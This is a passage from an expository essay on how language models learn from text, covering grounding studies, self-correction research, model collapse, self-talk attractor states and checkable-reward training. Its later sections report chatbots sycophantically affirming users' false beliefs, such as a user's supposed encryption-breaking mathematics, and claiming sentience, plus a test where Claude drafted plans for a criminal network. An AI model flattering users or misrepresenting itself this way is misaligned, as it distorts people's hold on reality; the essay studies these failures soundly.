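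Much of this came from ordinary word statistics, since counts of the words near colour names scored about 0.7. A stricter test compared the pattern of similarities among the 18 most common colour words with the pattern in the colour space, and the correlation was only about 0.25. Text seems to contain a rough map of the colours, with violet close to purple and far from olive.

Even if a model learns from text how words relate to one another, it still has to connect them to the world. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples would be enough to do this. They represented small worlds as text grids of zeros with a single 1, and labelled each grid with the direction of the 1. After 20 labelled grids, GPT-3, the largest model they tested, gave the right compass direction for a new grid 43% of the time, compared with 13%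 for guessing among the eight directions. In a harder version, the examples covered only some directions, such as north and east, and the models had to name others, such as south and west. GPT-3 was right 30% of the time, and the smaller models did about as well as guessing.

GPT-3 might have memorised similar grids from the web, so the researchers also rotated the compass, so that "north" might refer to the east side of the grid. The scores barely changed, at 46% and 29%. When they assigned the labels at random, the scores fell to 18% and 8%. GPT-3 had evidently learned how the directions relate to one another. With this kind of knowledge, one correction can fix several errors. A hiker who discovers that "north" on a badly printed map is really east can fix the other three directions without checking each one.

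### The look and sound of words

By 2023, developers were training leading models on images as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's exam scores with and without vision, and most of the differences are small. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam either way. Vision raised its score from 690 to 700 on the maths part of the SAT and from 157 to 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, but lowered it from 36 to 30 in one school mathematics contest. Exams like these mostly cover things that people can put into words, so they are a weak test of what vision adds.

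*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) introduces the H-Test, which is designed to expose what text leaves out. In each of its ten tasks, a model has to sort words or sentences into two groups by a feature that a reader would see or hear, such as a misplaced capital letter, a punctuation mark at the end, or a rhyme. The model gets 50 sorted examples but no statement of the rule. Guessing would score 50%. People scored perfectly, while GPT-3.5 scored 52%, Claude 2 about 60%, and the largest Llama 2 model 45%. Larger models from the same family mostly did no better than smaller ones, and a thousand extra training examples per task did not help GPT-3.5. Reasoning step by step generally lowered scores. One model, given "Kangaroo in the park Umbrella.", overlooked the full stop and reasoned about tranquil settings and bad weather.

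Lee and Lim attribute the poor results to the models' lack of senses, but a blind person reading Braille can easily find a full stop. For many of the tasks, a more likely cause is that models receive text as tokens, which hide the individual letters. The next generation of models did much better, with GPT-4o averaging 75% and Claude 3 Opus 76%. Both are multimodal, but an open model with added vision scored only 55%, and Lee and Lim could not explain the improvement.

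Sound has remained difficult for longer. According to *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026), leading commercial models correctly answered 94 to 96% of written questions about sound, though some of them had helped prepare the questions, which inflates the figure. Most of the models tested still failed on questions such as whether "cat" and "hat" rhyme. *Phun-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in Chinese, where models recalled pronunciations very well but generally did poorly on tasks that required using them.

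A model that can recall how two words are pronounced can work out whether they rhyme. Models seem to get rhymes wrong partly because they don't take that step. *P-CoT* (2025) guided text-based models through such problems step by step, as a teacher might, and they became much better at finding rhymes and counting syllables. A person who says "cat" and "hat" aloud hears the rhyme without having to work it out, even after wrongly deciding that the words don't rhyme.

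Some models can reason about shapes surprisingly well using only words. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave models and 100 people written instructions for building a picture in the mind, a task that psychologists have traditionally held requires a mental picture. For example, a capital D turned 90 degrees to the left with a J attached underneath looks like an umbrella. Of the 60 puzzles, 48 were new, so the models could not have read the answers to those. People averaged 2.85 out of 5, while GPT-5 scored 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.13, but its lead over people was not statistically significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons. The open models all did badly.

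o3's score fell to 2.77 when it had to generate an image at each step, while GPT-5's rose from 2.04 to 3.35 when it could reason for longer. These results suggest that a chain of thought can partly replace a mental picture, but they don't show that text is enough to learn about shapes, because the leading models had trained on images. People answered "I don't know" or something like it 54 times, and the models never did. That is less encouraging for correction, because someone who knows they are stuck can go and draw the letters.

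### How people and models rate the same words

The most thorough comparison of human and model concepts is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, June 2025). It covers about 4,400 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as pleasantness, excitement and size. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each sense, including the sense of the body's own state, and through movements of body parts such as the hands or mouth. A flower, for example, scores high for smell and low for use of the feet.

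The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, four times each. At first the models' replies were that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much people experience each thing. They then compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons that gave no clear evidence that the model agreed less.

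| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (such as pleasantness or size) | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory (such as sight or smell) | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor (such as hand or foot movements) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The averages show a similar pattern, with GPT-4's ratings correlating with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hands and arms. Xu and colleagues also compared overall patterns of similarity between words, because words that match on one rating can differ on others. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles. The two OpenAI models were again furthest from people on movement, while the Google models did about equally badly on movement and the senses.

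To explain the models' weakness on movement, Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write about their movements less often, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. The first explanation fits the carpenter who never writes about moving a wall plug. Hollander (2025), in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, used the original instructions from the survey of senses and movements and also found that models struggled to match people.

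GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not, so the researchers compared them to estimate what vision adds. For each feature, they measured how closely people's ratings followed their ratings for sight. The link was strong for how easily people can imagine a thing, and almost absent for taste. GPT-4 improved more on GPT-3.5 for features with a stronger link to sight. The strength of that link accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 features, and for 26% when Gemini was compared with PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, although none of the models had a sense of touch.

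This is suggestive, but GPT-4 was a better model than GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained either model to separate the causes. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3, which takes in only text, performed comparably to GPT-4. A strong enough model may therefore be able to get much of the same improvement without images.

### Thirty models, with and without vision

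Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. Their 30 models included pairs of a text-only model and a multimodal model built directly on it. The main test had 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions about sight, sound, touch, taste and smell, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. The human baseline, from seven graduate students, was 86%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%.

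Across four matched pairs, vision added an average of 2.3 percentage points. Qwen-Max, a text-only model, had the highest score of any model on the visual questions, at 61%, compared with 85% for people. The leading models did well on the other senses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 92%, compared with 88% for people. Most of the gap therefore came from vision, the one sense that developers had tried to supply.

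The hardest visual questions involved changing a shape or moving a body. No model could say on its first attempt which way the lower half of the numeral 3 opens when the numeral is cut in half horizontally. The answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the piece to the bottom of a heart and answered "up". Colour questions were easier. Extra training on visual questions like these raised GPT-4o mini's score from 58% to 79%, which suggests that text can teach more of this than the model had learned. Even then, it averaged 67% on the three spatial tasks, against 91% for people. The same training did not significantly help the Qwen2 models.

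Yang and colleagues also tested whether models represent a word as closer to its synonym than to its opposite. BERT, one of the text-only models in the colour study, had the highest overall score, 72%, and a version of it with added vision scored 64%. Many models placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", apparently because "sugarless" and "sugary" are spelled similarly.

Xu and colleagues measured something different, so their findings don't necessarily contradict these. Rating how visual a flower is requires a general association, which captioned photographs could easily strengthen. To say which way half a 3 opens, a model has to work out the result of a change, and a still picture of a 3 doesn't show anyone cutting it. Xu and colleagues also compared whole generations of models, so some of the improvement they found may have had nothing to do with images. When Yang and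 colleagues isolated the effect of vision, they found that it helped slightly, by 2.7 points on visual questions and 1.4 on the others. Both teams can be right if image training makes a model's associations more human without teaching it much about what happens when things move.

### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind also learn about appearances from language, using far less text than any model. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults knew about animals. Yang and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people born blind can learn a good deal about shape, texture and size through description and inference, but found it much harder than sighted people did to sort animals by colour.

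Another study by Bedny's group, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and gave similar reasons. They also made similar predictions about objects the researchers had invented. Language had evidently conveyed why things have the colours they do better than the colours themselves.

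Blind people show that a missing sense can leave someone ignorant of particular facts about a subject while their reasoning about it remains sound. They are an imperfect comparison for a text-trained model, because they can touch a banana, peel it and ask somebody about it, so their knowledge never rests on language alone.

### When plausibility gets in the way

Knowing what is plausible can also mislead, as when the students accepted bad arguments about cigarettes because the conclusions were true. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and several models logical problems, including arguments of that kind. Both were more accurate when the logically correct answer matched what they would expect of the world.

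What a model has learned about the world from text can therefore both help and distort its reasoning. Replacing the words in an argument with letters would remove plausible content that might distract the model, but it could also remove the help, because Song and colleagues report that models also do worse with abstract or unfamiliar content. Lampinen and colleagues tested models from before developers began training them to reason at length, so the effect they found may well be smaller now.

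A model's prior knowledge can also override what an image shows. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered images of well-known things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked leading multimodal models to count. The models averaged about 17% accuracy and tended to give the number that would have been right for the usual version. They gave the image too little weight, which means K was too small in the formula for weighing evidence.

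### Which physical failures remain

Song and colleagues collect many other failures of physical reasoning. In text, models have misjudged the size, weight and softness of objects, which objects are inside or on top of others, and what people can do with an object. With images, they have missed absurd details, miscounted overlapping objects and wrongly predicted where something would go after a collision. The survey appeared in February 2026, but the newest model it names is o3-mini, from January 2025, so it is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models are prone to than to how often current models make them.

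Some of these problems have clearly shrunk. Most of the models that Lee and Lim tested failed at imagining letters turned over, but by the end of 2025 the best models did better than people on a harder version of the task. Models still had trouble with rhyme and other uses of sound in 2026. Progress on keeping track of a changing scene is somewhere in between, as GPT-5.1's mixed success with the toy penguin suggests.

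Song and colleagues also mention a more ordinary cause of planning mistakes than the lack of physical experience. A model that writes a plan one step at a time has no built-in way to discover that an earlier step went wrong. They report that feedback and explicit error handling greatly reduce such mistakes. If so, some of the mistakes come from a lack of information about how the plan is going rather than from ignorance of the physical world.

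### Ignorance and correction

Gaps in sensory knowledge make correction harder in one way, because people use what they know about bodies and objects to check their own ideas. Someone who reads that a carpenter held a shelf in place with both hands while drilling the holes will probably wonder who was holding the drill. A reasoner with a poor understanding of hands may miss the problem, and rereading the sentence won't help, because the reasoner lacks the knowledge needed to notice it.

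But an outside check can make up for this. A person who has never seen colour can find out whether two socks match with a phone app that names colours aloud. Similarly, a model that is bad at rhyme could run a program that compares entries in a pronouncing dictionary. The models that miscounted the stripes, by contrast, had the picture but did not use it properly.

The ignorance of a model trained only on text does the most harm where people have no convenient way to measure something and rarely write down what they learn about it, such as how hard they can lean on a screwdriver before the screw head strips.

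## What happens when a model's reasoning has no outside check

Without an outside check, a reasoner can still review its own work, as when a person adds up a column of figures twice. A language model can write a criticism of its answer and then answer again, and in 2023 several research groups reported that this improved answers.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of the improvement to the design of the experiments. The earlier researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as the two matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of review with and without this help, on school maths problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

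| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews without help | With reviews stopped at a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The maths score of Llama 2, an open model, fell from 62% to 36.5% when it was asked to review its answers. The researchers tried three ways of asking GPT-4-Turbo for a review, and none raised its scores. They concluded that models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. The problem was worse on the common-sense questions because their wrong options usually sound relevant, and a request to look for problems could push a model towards one of them.

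The last column may not show that a model can repair a mistake once it knows there is one, because most of the gain on the common-sense questions could have come from being told whether each answer was right or wrong. These questions have five options, so someone who learns that an answer is wrong and guesses at random from the remaining options will find the right one within two tries half the time. That alone would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached. Telling the model whether it was right required no contact with anything physical.

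Getting copies of a model to criticise each other doesn't supply such a signal. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems for two rounds, which produced nine answers per problem and a score of 83.0%. A majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a second model's critique is not outside evidence unless that model has access to an independent observation. Otherwise, the critique is another inference from much the same record.

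### What newer models catch

Some models fail to correct mistakes they can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the rate of reaching the right result was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own answer. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the mistakes in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own answer.

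Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this gap. Tsui's explanation is that the examples people write for training rarely show anyone making a mistake and fixing it, whereas the text that reasoning models produce is full of such corrections. But planted mistakes are easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made on their own as a user's, the models caught only 4 to 11%. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest, in which case prompting them to look again would not have helped.

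Developers have since trained many models to reason at length, and these models often keep checking after they reach an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight such models. More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged. The checking took up 17 to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Training other models on solutions with more checks made them more accurate, but almost entirely because their first answers improved.

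Kang and colleagues counted only corrections that came after a model's first complete answer. If a model makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation and fixes it in the fifth, they record a correct first try. Their result therefore puts an upper bound on how much models gain from reviewing a finished answer, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they fix before reaching one.

A review can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones, and Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the balance:

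change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

A review changes accuracy by (1 − A) × R − A × H, where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a review repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 60% gains 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.05, or 9 points. A model that starts at 90% loses 1.5 points from the same review, because it has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. The break-even starting accuracy is R/(R + H), or about 86% in this example.

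Zhang tested 29 open models and found that review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. One small Llama model's maths accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, even though review changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones.

The balance between answers repaired and answers spoiled is much better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that required assigning "true" or "false" to each variable so that a long formula came out true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94% and spoiled no right answers. On very difficult expert questions, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 10.6% of all its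 answers and spoiled 9.3%.

In the logic puzzles, the formula is close to an outside check. The model substitutes the values itself and could make a mistake, but whether they satisfy the formula doesn't depend on what the model believed when it chose them. A model without a library or a laboratory has no similar check on its answer to an expert question about history or chemistry.

More recent models still show the same trade-off on a harder task. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 13 leading models to choose among designs for a computer system, using a simulator with a deliberate flaw. In half the problems, the flaw made the wrong design look best. In the other half, it changed the simulator's predictions, but the best design still looked best. Each model chose a design, then reviewed its choice and named any limitation of the simulator that mattered.

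Over 174 attempts, the review led GPT-5.6 Sol to correct 31 choices and make 10 worse, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 worse. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did well from the start and improved mainly by going back to sound recommendations they had first rejected. Across all the models, about a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design.

During these reviews, the models could open files they had skipped the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed part of the simulator's code in 4% of its first attempts, but in 80% of conversations by the end of the review. Some of its 31 corrections may therefore have come from new evidence rather than from reasoning alone.

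### Training a model on its own output

If a developer trains a model on text that an earlier model wrote, the new model can learn the earlier one's mistakes and pass them on to its successors. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse. The researchers took a small language model from Meta, trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole collection, and trained the next model on that. They repeated this for several generations. Later models did worse on real articles and produced sentences that the first would never have written. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits.

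Rare material disappears first, and this can happen even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose a collection has 100 pages about hanging shelves, two of which concern old lath-and-plaster walls. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new pages, each with a 2% chance of being about lath and plaster. If a topic has a share q of the collection and the model writes M pages, the chance that none of them covers the topic is

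(1 − q)^M

which here is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The next model trains only on the new pages. If they happen to include just one page on lath and plaster, the chance of losing the topic in the next round rises to 0.99^100, about 37%. If they include none, the topic is gone for good, because nothing in the collection could bring it back.

The chance that lath and plaster has disappeared is about 28% after two generations, just over half after five and about 70% after ten. If the process continues indefinitely, the topic has a 98% chance of disappearing and a 2% chance of filling the whole collection.

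Losing rare cases makes errors especially hard to correct, because those cases are often the exceptions that show where a general rule fails. The fact that the usual wall plug doesn't hold in lath and plaster may have appeared only on the two missing pages.

The example assumes that developers throw away the original pages. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers have no reason to do this. They trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write new stories, and either replaced the old collection with the new stories or added them to it. The models' errors on held-out stories grew from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the collection accumulated. Shumailov and colleagues had similarly found only minor losses when they kept just 10%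 of the original articles.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this for simple linear models. Suppose the first generation has an error of 1. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error after ten generations is 10, and it continues to grow. If the data accumulate, each generation has a smaller effect, because its output is a smaller share of the total. The error is then at most

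1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.65.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written the "original" stories. A fixed collection that the later models could not alter kept those models from degrading, and it didn't need to come from anyone with a body. Accumulating data worked less well with pictures of faces. The models still produced a variety of faces, but glasses and other accessories tended to disappear.

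Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 publications. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled and then levelled off. One team counted this as collapse, and another counted it as evidence against collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the worst predictions unrealistic, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

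The mathematical results also depend heavily on their assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens very quickly. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some researchers think keeping old data only delays the problem, and each generation of models may need fresh data from the world.

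A single round of training on machine-written text is not always harmful. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that the right mixture of natural and synthetic text can bring substantial benefits, though textbook-style synthetic text produced some of the patterns associated with collapse.

Filtering a model's output can also prevent collapse. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), researchers trained a model for 40 rounds on its own images of handwritten digits. Without filtering, the images degraded badly, but they stayed clear when a separate verifier removed the poor ones. However, the paper's analysis of a simpler model shows that a model trained this way eventually drifts towards the verifier's estimate of the truth.

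Similarly, an old archive can keep models from losing what people once knew, but it also preserves mistakes like Millikan's, which require new measurements to correct. Model collapse, however, results from losing information that was already in the text, so text is enough to prevent it.

### Models talking to copies of themselves

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' behaviour and safety, describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that had no set task. The copies usually began by discussing what it is like to be an AI. They then turned to gratitude and unity, and often ended with short mystical phrases and rows of symbols. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not trained the model to behave this way. It named the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor, after the term for a state that a process tends to reach from many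 starting points.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite a finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of a model followed this course. They also mention a possible explanation. If a model is slightly inclined to be warm and philosophical, each copy matches the other's tone and adds a little more. An increase of 10% per reply would multiply the original tendency by about 17 over 30 replies. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Bowman and Fish about the behaviour in *Claude Finds God*, also described it as a kind of feedback loop.

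Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, and found that conversations between copies of a model ended in a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the copies had no sides to argue. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached the spiritual or symbolic stage in the first half and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the stages, including those in its own conversations.

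These conversations keep arriving at the same place, whereas the gradual accumulation of random errors that LeCun's formula describes would take each one somewhere different. It is also not clear that the conversations contain errors. Nobody had asked the two copies a question, so there was no right answer to depart from, and a long conversation between two people can also end far from the subject it started on.

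Anthropic's automated safety tests are more worrying, because the model had a role or a task and about 13% of the conversations still reached the blissful state within 50 turns. In one, a tester was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by drawing up plans for a criminal network. By the end, it was writing single Chinese characters and short lines about a gateless gate and a pathless path.

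A model can't get much correction from a copy of itself, because the copy has the same inclinations and knowledge. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each moved from its usual end state towards its partner's, though some moved much further than others. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced, while Claude Haiku tended to draw others into its habit of commenting on the conversation. This influence came entirely through text and depended on which model had the stronger style, so a partner with a strong style could pull a model away from the truth as easily as towards it. To correct a factual claim, the pair would need something neither had produced, such as the result of a calculation or a report from someone outside the conversation.

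### People whose chatbot agrees with them

Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) argue in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that a model can learn reliably from its own reasoning only if at least one stage depends on an outside signal. They think people rarely have this problem, because perception and other people continually check a person's thinking. Long conversations with chatbots test this claim about people, since the user has a body and an ordinary life throughout.

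Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described one such case in The New York Times in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking with it and became convinced he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT kept replying that it was.

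*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Many of the participants came from a support group, so the study shows what these conversations are like but not how often they occur.

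Severe cases appear to be rare. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and judged that about 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even that rate could mean a lot of conversations.

Experiments show that the tendency to agree is widespread. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues, tested eight models on 16 scenarios in which a simulated user became steadily more deluded over 12 messages. On a scale from 0 (the reply stayed with reality) to 2 (it amplified the delusion), the average score was 0.91. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments with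 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

A chatbot that chooses what to report in order to please its user can make even an ideal reasoner nearly certain of something false. Kartik Chandra and colleagues showed this mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Their simulated user revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In each round, the user expresses an opinion, and the chatbot chooses what to report from the evidence it has.

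In a simplified version, a user is 60% sure of a false belief. Each piece of evidence points to the truth 60% of the time and to the falsehood 40% of the time, so one piece should multiply or divide the user's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In every round, the chatbot has three new pieces and reports one that supports the user's belief if there is one. The chance that at least one of the three supports it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

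In a typical run of ten rounds, the user hears ten true reports, eight supporting and two opposing. If the user takes them for a fair sample, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 17 (1.5 × 1.5⁶), which makes the user 94% sure. Ten reports chosen at random would typically have included four supporting and six opposing, and would have left the user 40% sure.

Chandra and colleagues found that the problem persists when the chatbot can report only true things, and also when the user knows it may be trying to please them. Warning users helps less than it seems to, because a user with a true belief would also hear many supporting reports. It can therefore be hard to tell from the conversation alone whether the chatbot is flattering the user or honestly agrees.

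The model leaves out the rest of the user's life, where the check should come from. Suppose the user in the example also runs a test, and its result is 20 times more likely if the belief is false than if it is true. The odds that the belief is true fall from 17 to 1 to slightly less than even. A single good observation can therefore undo most of the effect of ten flattering rounds, provided the user makes it and takes it at face value.

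This often doesn't happen, partly because everyday life seldom tests the beliefs in these conversations. If Brooks had believed he could walk through a closed door, he would soon have found out he was wrong, but nothing in his daily life could show him whether his mathematics broke encryption. The same is true of the belief that a chatbot is conscious, and of many beliefs about conspiracies. These cases fit Peirce's suspicion that experience keeps people logical mainly about practical matters.

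A chatbot can also help a user explain away the evidence they do get. A carpenter whose shelf falls has to think of his own excuse, but a user can describe a setback to a chatbot and get a fluent one within seconds. If an expert doesn't answer the user's letter, for example, the excuse may be that the idea is too far ahead of its time. Although the chatbot's reply feels like a second opinion, it depends on what the user has already said. It therefore fails the first condition for an outside check, as did the illnesses that the typhoid physician caused.

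Illness, lack of sleep and loneliness probably matter as well. Some people may already have been growing deluded before they opened the chatbot, and chat logs alone can't show how they would have fared without it. The logs also omit people for whom the ordinary checks may have worked, such as those who mentioned a strange idea to a friend, heard that it was nonsense and dropped it.

Another chatbot finally changed Brooks's mind. He described his discovery to Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in the earlier conversation, and it replied that the chance of his being right was close to zero. Gemini had no more contact with the physical world than ChatGPT did. When the reporters had Gemini and Claude continue from various points in Brooks's original conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had, so Gemini was not simply a more sceptical model.

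## Proof checkers, program tests and rewards that correct a model without a body

Allan Brooks, who believed that his mathematics could break internet encryption, could have tested that belief at home. A friend could have encrypted a message with a secret key and given him the scrambled text, and his method would either have recovered the message or failed. A language model connected to a program interpreter could run the same test without a body, and the result wouldn't depend on the conversation that came before it. Developers now use automatic tests of this kind to train models as well as to check their work.

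### Judging an answer before anyone acts on it

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI has nearly used up what it can learn from human writing, and that future systems will learn mostly from what happens when they act. Silver is known for AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, and Sutton for his work on reinforcement learning.

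Silver and Sutton distinguish two sources of reward. In human prejudgement, an expert judges a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. A grounded reward is based on what happens afterwards. (Grounding here concerns the correction of error, not meaning.) For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward, even though the judge is still a person. Silver and Sutton think that prejudgement limits what a model can achieve, because a rater who underrates a good idea trains the model to avoid it.

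Silver and Sutton's main example is that a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton warn that without similar contact with reality, even a very sophisticated model will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

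The example shows that somebody has to investigate the world, but it doesn't have to be the one doing the reasoning. Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit without measuring it himself, and a model trained on the scientific literature of 1910 would have had the same figures. It could not have had the 1919 measurements of starlight bending near the sun, which confirmed his theory, because nobody had made them yet.

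A reward can also come from the environment and still be weak evidence that an answer is true. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes likes. The eater's pleasure is a suitable measure of a cake recipe because the recipe was meant to produce it. A reader's pleasure at a claim about encryption is also a consequence of the answer, but a flattering falsehood can produce it too.

### Sutton and Patel on whether text provides ground truth

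In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel pressed Sutton on whether predicting text gives a model any ground truth, meaning a standard that makes its answers right or wrong. Sutton said it does not. He thinks a language model learns what a person said in some situation, and nothing in that training defines the right thing to say, whereas a learner that predicts what the world will do can check its prediction against what happens.

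Patel replied that next-token prediction is exactly this, because training compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should output, whereas a real prediction would be about what the world does in response. He also said that a model in use makes no changes when something unexpected happens. Patel pointed to chains of thought in which a model drops one approach to a problem and tries another.

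As Patel says, a prediction can be right or wrong, but it is checked against what an author wrote rather than against how much weight a wall plug can hold. Sutton is right that ordinary use doesn't change a model's internal numbers, but he overstates this when he says that models make no changes, since an agent whose program crashes usually writes the next version differently.

They also disagreed about whether imitation is a useful start. Patel suggested that text teaches a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. Sutton objected that prior knowledge has to be knowledge of something, which requires a standard of truth. When Patel asked about models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that "the math problems are different" and that a model solving them can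 have the goal of finding a proof.

### How a checkable reward changes a model

Training with a checkable reward starts from a model that has already learned from text. It repeats the following steps over many thousands of problems:

1. The developer's program gives the model a problem whose result a computer can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a function that has to pass a set of tests.
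2. The model writes several attempts. These differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. The check gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
5. Training makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.

The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised a simple formula for the fourth step:

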